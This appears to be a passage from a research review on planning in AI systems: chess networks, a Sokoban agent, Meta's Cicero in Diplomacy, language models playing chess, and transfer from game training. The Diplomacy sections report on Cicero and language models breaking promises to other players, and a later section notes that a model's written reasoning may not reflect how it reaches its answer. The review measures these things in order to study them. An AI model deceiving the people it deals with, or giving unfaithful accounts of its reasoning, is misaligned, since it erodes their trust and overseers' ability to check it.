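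The researchers also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first one. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million, reduced the chance of the right move by at least as much as a drop from 50% to 18%. A small program that read only the network's internal numbers could predict the player's move after the current one with 92% accuracy.

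Jenner and colleagues' results are good evidence that Leela sometimes looks ahead, but not that it usually does. They wanted positions in which look-ahead was likely, so from 900,000 puzzles they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In 83% of those, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

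*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a later study of the same network, reports signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though this behaviour varies greatly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, for which the network finds the right move in its middle layers and then abandons it. It concludes that learned preferences override the look-ahead, which means that a network can contain a working planner and still not act on what the planner finds.

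Leela's network learned from a search, as AlphaZero's did, so it may simply have copied one. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had no search to copy. It learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error, without a search program or a separate world model. Sokoban requires some foresight, because a box pushed into a corner stays there. The researchers trained simple probes to read from the agent's internal numbers which way it would later push each box and which squares it would step on. They found that the agent formed whole routes before acting and revised them when they failed. When they altered the internal numbers to represent a different route, the agent tended to follow that one. The agent began to form plans at about the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra computing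 time before moving.

This is strong evidence that training can produce planning without anyone building a planner. The agent had learned a method resembling a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares at the same time. But the network's design let it repeat the same computation several times before each move, which probably made such a method easier to learn.

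### Unfamiliar boards

A planner that works out consequences afresh should cope with an unusual position much better than one that relies on familiar patterns. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size as the one by Ruoss and colleagues, but to copy Stockfish's best move instead of predicting the value of every move. They removed all positions with unusual sets of pieces from the training data, such as three white queens or two bishops of one player on squares of the same colour. Then they tested the network on these and on stranger boards:

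| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

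The network almost always followed the rules, even on boards unlike any it had seen. The quality of its moves declined much more. The last column exaggerates this decline, because an opening position has many reasonable moves and a puzzle usually has only one. But on the boards full of knights and rooks, only 13.8% of the network's moves were among Stockfish's top ten.

Whole games give a fairer comparison. In ordinary chess, the network came third in a tournament with five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back row, it came fifth. The shuffle doesn't change Stockfish's search, but it prevents the network from using the openings it has learned. On Lichess, where the network also played humans, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people can't use their memorised openings in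 Chess960 either.

The network did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. It came last, with 31 wins in 250 games as White and, as the paper's table of results implies, 45 in 250 as Black. The paper gives 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours. The network won somewhat more often as Black, with an unfamiliar goal, than as White, with an unfamiliar army.

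Stockfish can't play Horde at all, because its goal is checkmate and White has no king for Black to attack. The researchers had to use Fairy-Stockfish, which has the rules of many variants built in. So explicit search doesn't adapt to a new goal by itself either. But a programmer can find the goal in a search program's code, whereas nobody knows which of the network's 270 million parameters to change.

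These tests have two weaknesses as evidence about planning. The network was far weaker than the one by Ruoss and colleagues, and a stronger one might do better. Mészáros and colleagues also measured only its moves, so the results do not show whether the network had an internal look-ahead that failed on strange boards or had none at all.

### An algorithm or part of a skill

The case that planning is a detachable algorithm rests on AlphaGo Zero and its successors. Their designers used the same search in chess, shogi and Go, and with small changes in video games. They could also turn the search on and off to measure how much it improved play. The case is weaker because the search can do little alone. With a random network, it plays random Go, and breadth-first search with a trained network does worse than playing the network's first choice without search.

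On the other reading, training produces planning inside a skill, and the Sokoban agent is the best evidence for this. Leela shows how closely such planning may be tied to its subject. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 components of the network that each follow the legal moves of one type of piece, including 22 for knights. When the winning line involves a knight move, the knight components appear to help work out what the knight would do on its new square. Nobody could extract this look-ahead and use it to play shogi, let alone to plan a budget, because it consists partly of chess knight moves.

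People may plan in both ways at once. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a theory in which a person thinks a few steps ahead and then judges the resulting situation by habit, much as AlphaGo Zero's search stops at a position and uses the network's estimate of its value. They also mention proposals that people form habits from the results of planning as well as from experience. If so, a chess master's quick judgement contains the results of many earlier calculations, and no test could cleanly separate her planning from her knowledge of chess.

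The two readings are compatible, because the same look-ahead can run as a separate program or inside a network, but they have different implications for a new domain. An engineer can copy a search program to a new domain in an afternoon, but it will be of little use until it can predict the consequences of actions and judge them. AlphaZero's training procedure provides the judgement, and MuZero's provides both abilities, for any game that a machine can play millions of times. For a task that happens once, such as organising a tournament, the knowledge has to come from a source other than repeated play.

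## Cicero: a planner and a language model joined to play Diplomacy

Playing the board game Diplomacy against itself, even millions of times, doesn't teach a machine to play well with people. Players have to choose moves and also negotiate in words, so the game tests whether a machine can combine planning with language, which chess doesn't. In 2022 researchers at Meta joined a planner to a language model in a program called Cicero, which did better than most of the people it played.

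In Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power before the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 supply centres wins outright. On most turns the players first talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time, without being bound by any promises they made. A unit can move, stay where it is or support another unit, including one that belongs to another player. When two equally supported units try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so a player without allies makes little progress.

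A program that trains against itself can in principle become unbeatable in a two-player game such as chess, but in a game with allies it may settle on conventions that people don't share. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier program of this kind that was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but played badly with several humans, even when nobody was allowed to talk.

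### From the board to a message

The paper illustrates Cicero's method with a turn in which Cicero plays England. England has proposed to France that they both try to move into the English Channel, so that each blocks the other. France declines because it needs its fleet further west to defend against Italy. Cicero has to decide what move to make and how to reply.

Cicero first predicts every player's orders. A network trained on human games uses the board and the conversation to estimate how likely a person would be to give each set of orders. A network that imitates people in this way is easy to fool. In one position, it gave a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had agreed to nothing, and the network now gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement.

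Cicero therefore corrects the imitation with a planning algorithm called piKL, which assumes that players want a good result but also tend to do what people usually do. The predicted probability of a set of orders *a* is proportional to

τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*) / λ).

Here τ(*a*) is the probability the imitation network assigns to the orders *a*, Q(*a*) is the score the player can expect from them, and a larger λ gives more weight to habit. Suppose people in some position retreat 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, but attacking is worth 0.16 of the total score and retreating only 0.10. The predicted chance of an attack is 23% with λ at 0.3, 65% at 0.03, and almost 100% at 0.001. Cicero used a range of values from about 0.001 to 0.3 to allow for both opponents who play by habit and opponents who calculate. Since the best orders for one player depend on what the others do, Cicero repeated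 the calculation many times and averaged the results, which brought the predictions close to an equilibrium. The expected scores came from a network trained through self-play, as in AlphaZero, but with play kept closer to human habits.

Cicero then picks the orders that do best against these predictions, in this case moving its London fleet to the North Sea. It also picks the French orders that would suit it best among those France is reasonably likely to give, such as a move from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic. The two sets of orders form the "intent". A language model with 2.7 billion parameters receives the intent, the board and the conversation, and writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then." This reverses the division of labour in LLM-Modulo, where the language model proposes the plan and other programs check it.

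Cicero filters candidate messages before sending them. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and they rejected 53% of candidate messages in games against people. Another filter rejects messages that contradict Cicero's planned orders. A third estimates how each message would change the recipient's behaviour and drops the most damaging ones. Cicero needs this last filter because its messages describe its real plans, and a player it plans to attack could use that information.

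Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so conversation can also change its moves. In one test position, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero predicts with 85% confidence that England's fleet will withdraw, and it pulls back its own forces. If England refuses angrily, Cicero attacks. If England accepts on condition that Cicero abandons Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

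### Results against people and in simulation

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Its 82 opponents did not know that one of the players was a program. Each game's points were divided among the seven players in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held, so equally skilled players would average 14.3%. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

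To test the intents, the team asked two Diplomacy experts to rate messages in 126 situations. Both had co-written the paper, but they didn't know which version of the program had written each message.

| What the language model received | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

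These ratings show that the intents improved the messages, but not that better messages won more games. The team's *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) report simulated games in which one version of Cicero faced either six programs that imitated human players or six copies of the complete Cicero:

| Version | Score against six imitators | Score against six Ciceros |
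|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| No intents and no filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| No nonsense filters | 35.8% | not tested |
| Neither sends messages nor considers them | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Expected scores learned from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

Brown and colleagues warn against concluding from the scores that the intents and filters were useless or slightly harmful. The imitators had learned that friendly players send many messages, so they became friendly to anyone who sent many, whatever the messages said. Filters reduce the number of messages and so lower the score. Against copies of Cicero, extra messages made little difference. Neither kind of opponent is a good substitute for a person who notices nonsense and stops trusting the sender.

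The league games offer a better measure of what talking contributed. Brown and colleagues counted how often Cicero and another player coordinated, with one supporting a move that the other actually made. Cicero's plans at the start of each turn, before any talk, would have produced 2.1 such cases per game. Its final orders produced 2.6, and the human players managed 3.5. Talking therefore helped Cicero coordinate, but it still did so less often than the human players.

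### How the engineers made the parts fit

The planner and the language model could work together because people had designed a common format for them, called an intent, which is a list of orders in the game's notation. The planner can produce intents, and the language model can turn them into English. But the team's 12.9 million training messages, taken from human games, weren't labeled with intents, and nobody could ask the players what they had meant.

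The team trained another model to infer the intents. The orders that players gave at the end of the turn were unreliable labels, because players lie and change their minds. The team therefore removed from this model's training data the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. When labelling a message, they also cut off the conversation at that point and added invented replies in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. These and other changes raised the share of correctly inferred orders from 77% to 97% on 194 messages that the team had labelled by hand.

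The team also adapted the planner to a game in which players talk, although its value network never read any messages. During self-play, they kept different players' orders correlated, as private agreements do in human games. Against six opponents who coordinated, a program using the resulting value network scored 55%, compared with 47% for one trained on the assumption that players act independently. Against opponents who did act independently, the first program scored 22% and the second 26%.

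Cicero is thus a clear case of attachability. Its designers trained the language model and the planner's value network separately, and in the simulations they could replace or remove either. The planning algorithm, piKL, is somewhat portable, since Brown and colleagues report that it predicts strong human players in chess, Go and the card game Hanabi better than imitation alone. But the connection between the planner and the language model does not carry over to other tasks. If the chess club's secretary negotiates with the caretaker of a hall, for example, no rulebook lists the orders that each of them can give, so an engineer would have to invent a new kind of intent and label new conversations with it. Cicero's designers had to work out how to combine its parts, whereas some of the coordinators in a later section learn to do this.

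The format was limiting even within Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero represented a conversation only in terms of the current turn's orders. It did not predict how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game, and its planner could not direct the language model to ask a question or explain a decision.

### How much the talking mattered

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate Cicero's strategy from its conversation. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best kind of communication gained them an average of 0.2 supply centres over random messages, and the true effect could easily be zero. By comparison,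 playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

This seems to conflict with the simulation in which a Cicero that ignored all talk scored 10.5% instead of 14.3%. But that program played against six others that could all make agreements with one another, whereas the talkers in the later experiment had only two partners each. The earlier simulation also suggests that strategy is important, because a poorer value network lowered the score at least as much as ignoring talk did.

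Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with people, who knew that computers were playing. Cicero filled 99 of the 168 places and won 20 games. It would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. When Cicero suggested a move that a human player had not planned, the player adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. Distrust of computers may explain part of this gap, since players could usually tell by the end of a game which opponents were programs.

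Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered communication. That is probably right, but its strategy drew on some knowledge of communication, because the planner started from predictions of how people who talk to each other behave.

Whether Cicero kept its word is harder to establish. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which draws on the experience of Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, its designers had strategic reasons for aligning its messages with its plans, and it generally did not lie about what it was doing. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to compare promised moves with actual ones, and found a broken commitment in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were genuine. Cicero could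 also break a promise without lying, by changing its plan after sending the message. Human players suspected it of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from other people.

### Language models without a separate planner

Later programs have given the language model a larger role. *DipLLM* (2025) trained one to choose the moves in the version of the game without negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) had general language models play the full game with no special training. The same model negotiates and gives the orders, so no engineer has to design a format for intents.

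It needs a harness, though, and this one does some of a planner's work. The harness describes the board in words, finds the shortest path from each unit to nearby enemies and supply centres, and lists every legal order. It also keeps a private diary for the model and a record of which players are friends or enemies. If the model gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again, and if that fails, the unit stays where it is.

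Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small language model. The score is the number of years survived, up to 25, plus the number of supply centres held, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi K2 with 40.6, and Gemma 3 12B came last with 29.4. If neither o3 nor Gemma won any games early, o3 typically finished with about sixteen centres and Gemma with about four. The models didn't play against people or Cicero, so we can't tell from these scores whether a general model can do without Cicero's planner. Stronger models have appeared since.

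The models had trouble with both the rules and the strategy. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders, although they were given a list of legal ones. They also left too many units standing still. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with plain instructions and 9 of 10 with instructions that emphasized attacking. It could evidently carry out attacks, but people had to supply the strategy.

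Negotiating may even have made o3 play worse. It outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation, but by only 0.65 with it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations with its allies made o3 less likely to take their territory.

They also checked whether four of the models kept their promises, using another language model as the judge. The models broke between 35% and 51% of them. Cicero's 0.8% isn't comparable because it is a share of all messages, including the many that promise nothing. The models broke promises to support another player's unit most often, between 66% and 76% of the time. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of strategy, since the models kept the promises that required them to give up the least. But some of the broken promises may simply have been sincere offers that the model failed to turn into a legal order, since the models seldom gave support orders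 and those they gave were often invalid. Cicero was less prone to this failure because it chose its orders first and then wrote a message to fit them.

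## Language models at chess, and what training on games teaches them

General language models can play Diplomacy without a separate planner, but in those tests they faced only other language models. Chess allows a stricter comparison because engines of known strength are available at every level. It can also test two claims in the dispute about planning. If planning comes with broad competence, language models should play well without help from a chess program, since they have broad competence and have been trained on a vast amount of text about chess. If planning is one ability that works everywhere, a model that gets better at planning by playing games should also improve at other tasks.

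### An old model that outplayed its successors

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model that continues whatever text a user supplies. When users supplied the record of a chess game, it often continued with sensible moves. ChessBenchLLM, a leaderboard run by one enthusiast, rates it 1643 on the Lichess scale, about the level of an ordinary club player. The chat version of GPT-3.5 is rated −500, and GPT-4, which is far more capable in most other respects, is rated 6.

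These low numbers mostly reflect illegal moves. The leaderboard has no minimum rating, and its author fixed the rating of a program that plays random legal moves at 400, the lowest that Lichess allows. ChessBenchLLM gives a language model one retry after an illegal move, and the model forfeits the game if the retry is also illegal. Only 48% of the chat model's moves were legal at the first attempt, so it would forfeit after about four moves on average. Its rating is a poor measure of how well it would choose among legal moves.

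GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's moves were legal 99.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that chess appears in training text mainly as lists of moves, which a text-completion model can continue directly, while training for conversation moved the chat models away from that format. Broader models are not necessarily better at chess. A November 2024 version of GPT-4o is much broader than GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct but has a rating of −53 on the same leaderboard.

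### Failing to move and moving badly

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, designed a test that counts failures to follow instructions separately from bad play. For every move, their harness opens a new conversation in which the model can ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. The model loses if it fails three times to choose a valid action or uses up ten turns of conversation without moving. The researchers tested more than 50 models, most of them in 30 games as Black against a random mover. The table shows how the games ended:

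| Model | Broke the instructions | Drew | Was checkmated | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of reasoning models | 24.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 45.4% |
| Average of other models | 71.9% | 24.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| o3, medium effort | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.0% | 16.7% | 0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Max, which is not a reasoning model, followed the instructions perfectly but never won. Its games lasted almost to the limit of 100 moves a side, although its opponent played at random. Stockfish beats the same opponent in an average of 32 moves, according to Saplin. Saplin had run an earlier version of the experiment, in which no language model won a game, and remarked that the models could comment soundly on their moves but played as if they had no goal of winning. Qwen2.5-Max could thus carry out every step of a chess game without directing its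 moves toward a win.

Reasoning models did much better, and they also chose better moves. Kolasani and colleagues call a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, blundered on 31% of its moves, compared with 4% for o4-mini at medium reasoning effort.

The researchers then matched the strongest models with an adjustable chess engine. They estimated that o3, at low effort, had a rating of 758 on Chess.com's scale, where the average player has 611. The estimate is rough, since the model scored 72% against the engine's 750-rated level, which alone would imply a rating of about 950, but only 3% against a level rated 1375. The researchers also counted engine games in which the model ran out of time, though they had left such games out of the comparison with the random mover.

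Some of the weakness came from carrying out the steps of a turn rather than from choosing moves. When the researchers put the board and the legal moves into the prompt, so that making a move was the only action left, o4-mini's score against the random mover rose from 73% to 97%, counting a draw as half a win. At low effort, the model could evidently choose good enough moves, but it lost points when it also had to ask for the board and the legal moves before moving, which is a very simple form of integration.

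In another experiment, the researchers combined models with opposite faults. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned well about chess but often broke the instructions, while GPT-4.1-mini followed instructions but played badly. When the two reasoning models were among those suggesting moves and GPT-4.1-mini gave the final answer, every game ran to its natural end, and the combination won far more often than the reasoning models did alone. This is a small success for attachability, since the models had not trained together. But the combination needed a competent player, as groups of only non-reasoning models still won no games.

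A full game mixes so many abilities that a loss is hard to diagnose. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, therefore wrote 3,500 questions in five categories, roughly in the order in which people learn chess:

| Category | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Structural | Which moves are legal, or what does the board look like after 15 half-moves? |
| Motifs | Where is there a pin or a fork? |
| Short Tactics | What is the first move of this puzzle's solution? |
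| Position Judgment | Which of these numbers is closest to the engine's evaluation? |
| Semantic | Which of these similar expert comments belongs to this position? |

The models that Wen and colleagues tested had weaknesses in all five. Those weaknesses included structural questions, which require no judgement about which move is best, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation for weak play. In terms of the planning formula, the models also had an unreliable world model, and a player who is wrong about where the bishop stands will plan badly however well she searches.

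### How far the gap has closed

In 2025 Google and the data-science website Kaggle opened Game Arena, where language models play each other at chess. Chessdom reports that the models received only text, without tools or any check on their moves, and that o3 won the opening exhibition. The exhibition was a knockout, so chance could play a large part. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains that the permanent ranking is based instead on many games between every pair of models. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash later took the top two places in that ranking, well ahead of the Gemini 2.5 models.

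Ranking language models against each other doesn't show how strong they are by human standards. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) provides a human comparison, using 100 positions that a program generated for the test. When Epoch published it that December, the best model solved less than 40% of them. Five human players, rated 1700 to 2400, each tried a somewhat harder sample of 20. The best two each solved 75%, and the weakest solved 40%. *ChessArena* (2026) reports that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players.

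Newer models have overtaken that result. In mid-November 2026, ChessBenchLLM listed these ratings, with the amount of reasoning effort in brackets:

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
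| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
| Maia-1100 | 1628 | fixed | 537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 645 | 534–757 | 68 |
| Random mover | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |

The best general models now therefore play about as well as strong club players and have passed the 2023 text-completion model, but only reasoning models have done so. The 2023 model still has the highest rating of any language model that answers without reasoning first, about 1,000 points above GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off. This suggests that the improvement comes largely from working through a position before answering, and much less from knowing more about chess.

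Reasoning doesn't guarantee good chess. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has a rating of 501 even at its highest effort, compared with 2178 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appeared two months earlier. Both are broad models that reason before they answer, so breadth can't easily explain a gap of nearly 1,700 points. One of them may have had more chess in its training. About 3% of GPT-5.5's moves were also illegal, enough to forfeit many long games, which probably widens the gap.

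Kolasani and colleagues compared their models' chess ratings with the models' scores on competitive programming problems to see whether the two skills were linked. The correlation was 0.69, which would be substantial, but it came from so few models that chance alone would produce one as large about 9% of the time.

### High scores from narrow training

Another way to improve a language model's chess is to train it only on chess. Tang, whose experiment with critics appeared earlier, built KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as ChessGPT. Tang trained it only on 13.4 million chess positions, nearly all from puzzles, each paired with its best move. On the checkmate puzzles from the experiment with critics, KinGPT found a correct move at the first attempt in 84.6% of positions, compared with 27.9% for the better of the two ChessGPT models.

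Tang also compared KinGPT with C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to reason about chess puzzles in words. Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT chose the right first move 70.3% of the time and C1-4B 53.6%. The models answered different random samples of puzzles, so the comparison is inexact. KinGPT's lead was widest on puzzles about trapped pieces (48.1% to 13.6%), but it was also large on elementary patterns such as forks and pins.

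Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that high puzzle scores are not evidence of wider understanding. KinGPT succeeds at chess puzzles and can't do anything else. Its success doesn't show how the larger models solve them. Tang also didn't look inside KinGPT to see whether it only matches patterns. It may also do more than match patterns, since Leela's network, which also answers without a search program, looks ahead in some positions.

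Tang has better evidence against one claim by ChessGPT's developers. They had reported that the model's accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt included an evaluation of the position, and they took its success at finding checkmates as a sign that it understood the rules. On Tang's puzzles, a similar hint, the number of moves to checkmate, raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. An ability that depends so heavily on the choice of puzzles or the wording of the prompt is unlikely to be general planning.

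Another version of KinGPT trained only on games that Stockfish had played against weaker versions of itself. It found the right move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions and produced no legal move in most of them. Tang suggests that training on games may not easily produce skill at puzzles. If so, skills would be failing to transfer even within chess. However, this version trained on only about 55,000 positions, roughly 1/240 as many as the version trained on puzzles, and went through each one thousands of times in training. It may have failed because it memorised those positions.

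### A chess network that a language model can read

Chess engines play far better than general language models but cannot explain their moves. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tried to combine strong play with explanation by joining a recent version of Leela's network to SmolLM3, a small general language model with little knowledge of chess. They connected the two with a bridge, a set of new layers that lets the language model read the chess network's internal numbers while it writes. They called the combined system QUEEN.

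At first the researchers trained only the bridge and some new word symbols for squares and pieces, and left the two networks unchanged. The training questions had answers that a program could check, such as which piece stands on a square or which checks Black can give. Later questions were about the position after up to eight more moves. By the end, the combined model answered 96% of the hardest kind of question correctly. It was then trained to write explanations, using about 8,400 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, after which its playing strength was 1782.

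The rest of the training resembled AlphaZero's, but in words. For each position, the model named three promising moves and explained the position that each would produce. Another language model combined these into one explanation of the original position, including why one move was best and what was wrong with the others. Stockfish helped to filter out bad examples. The model then learned to write the combined explanation directly, so that its next round of analysis started from a higher level. After seven rounds its rating had risen to 2697, close to the 2730 of the median grandmaster on Lichess. In the same 32-game test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. Sol's rating is nearly 500 points higher than on ChessBenchLLM, because such ratings depend heavily on the opponents, the prompt and how illegal moves are treated.

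QUEEN is a clear case of attachability, because its chess network and its language model came from separate projects. It needed both the chess network and the preparatory questions. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the effect of removing each at the stage when the model had a rating of 1782 and chose an acceptable first move in 73.9% of puzzles. Replacing the chess network with a description of the board in words lowered that share to 9.7%, and keeping the network but leaving out the questions lowered it to 1.3%. In both cases the rating fell to 514, the number they assign to a model that loses every game.

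Cicero's engineers had to design a format for passing plans to its language model, whereas QUEEN's bridge learned its own. Learning the format saves some design work, but people still had to write the questions, and Stockfish had to evaluate the moves. The researchers suggest using the same method in robotics and in operating computers. Those fields would also need a strong expert network, and few of their tasks have an evaluator as reliable as Stockfish.

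QUEEN still plays less well than Leela's network does alone, so putting chess knowledge into words costs some strength. The tests on 1,000 tactical puzzles also give a hint of what each part contributes. Bhaskar and colleagues asked each model for its best move and the continuation it expected, and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Dividing the second column below by the first gives the share of well-begun lines that also continued without a mistake:

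| Model | First move not a mistake | Whole line without a mistake | Share of well-begun lines completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 91.6% | 68.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 66.9% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9% | 65.1% | 79% |

QUEEN was much better at finding the first move, but when the general models found it, they were slightly more likely than QUEEN to complete the line correctly. This fits the idea that the chess network provides an excellent evaluation of the current position, while following a line several moves ahead in words depends on something else. The comparison is not quite fair to QUEEN, because the extra puzzles it began correctly were probably harder, and the models may have given lines of different lengths.

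QUEEN plays better chess than Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol, but its explanations scored lowest for their use of chess concepts. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN's explanations 2.76 out of 5, Gemini's 3.30 and its own 3.61. A judge may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that QUEEN sometimes describes patterns that are not on the board.

The researchers also checked whether QUEEN copies Leela's top move and then justifies it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 54% of the time. That rules out exact copying, though different choices are easy to get when the moves are so close in strength.

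### Whether training on games helps elsewhere

KinGPT could not have shown any benefit outside chess, because it had no other skills to improve. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Yunfei Xie and colleagues tested for such a benefit by training a general model with 7 billion parameters that can read images. They trained it on the arcade game Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets a reward for good ones. The model's average score on mathematics problems with pictures rose by about three percentage points, although the training contained no mathematics. A model that other researchers had trained on mathematics from the same starting point gained slightly less.

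Liu, Guertler and colleagues reported larger gains the same year in *SPIRAL*. They had a language model with 4 billion parameters play against copies of itself at Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one round of betting. Its results improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. As a control, they trained the same model to imitate 25,000 games by expert players. It improved less, so exposure to good play does not explain the whole benefit. The researchers attribute the benefit to habits useful in both poker and mathematics, such as breaking a problem into parts, considering each case separately and weighing outcomes by their probability.

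These habits are close to planning as the first section defined it, so the result looks like planning that moved from one domain to another. But the gains could have a more ordinary cause, because the 4-billion-parameter model had not yet had the usual training in following instructions and answering questions. Almost any reinforcement learning might teach such a model to write out its reasoning and put its answer in the required place, and both would raise its mathematics score.

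*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Rulin Shao and colleagues, shows how serious this problem can be. They trained a mathematics model from the Qwen family, the same family as the SPIRAL model, and rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards can't teach planning or mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Models from two other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. An experiment on games therefore needs a control group with random rewards and should include models from several families.

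One of SPIRAL's results fits this explanation. When the researchers trained a model that already reasoned at length, the average gain was only 2.0%. A new ability learned from poker might have produced a larger gain, though a stronger model also has less room to improve. The objection about answer format applies less to *Play to Generalize*, because its model had already learned to follow instructions, but its gain was also small.

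Research on mathematics training suggests that the method matters more than the subject. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those good at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. They then trained one general model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its results in other areas, including science questions, programming and planning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, often made it worse outside mathematics. This resembles SPIRAL's finding that playing helped more than imitating experts.

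If reinforcement learning produces broad gains whether a model trains on mathematics or poker, those gains are weak evidence that games in particular develop a planning ability. The model may instead be learning a general habit of working through a problem before answering. That habit would still transfer to other tasks, and an executive needs it, but it is much less than the ability to organise a tournament.

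We can't tell which explanation is right by reading a model's written reasoning. Google cites its models' "thoughts" about pawn structure and king safety as evidence of strategic reasoning, and SPIRAL identifies its three habits in much the same way. But Tang points to an experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues in which models did as well or better after training on wrong or incoherent reasoning steps. The written reasoning may therefore not accurately reflect how a model reaches its answer.

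A stricter experiment would train one copy of a model on games that require looking ahead and another on games that do not, with the same rewards for format and answers of similar length. Both copies would be tested on the disguised Blocksworld problems. If only the copy trained to look ahead improved, answer format and longer reasoning could not easily explain the difference.

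## Separate coordinators for language models and tools

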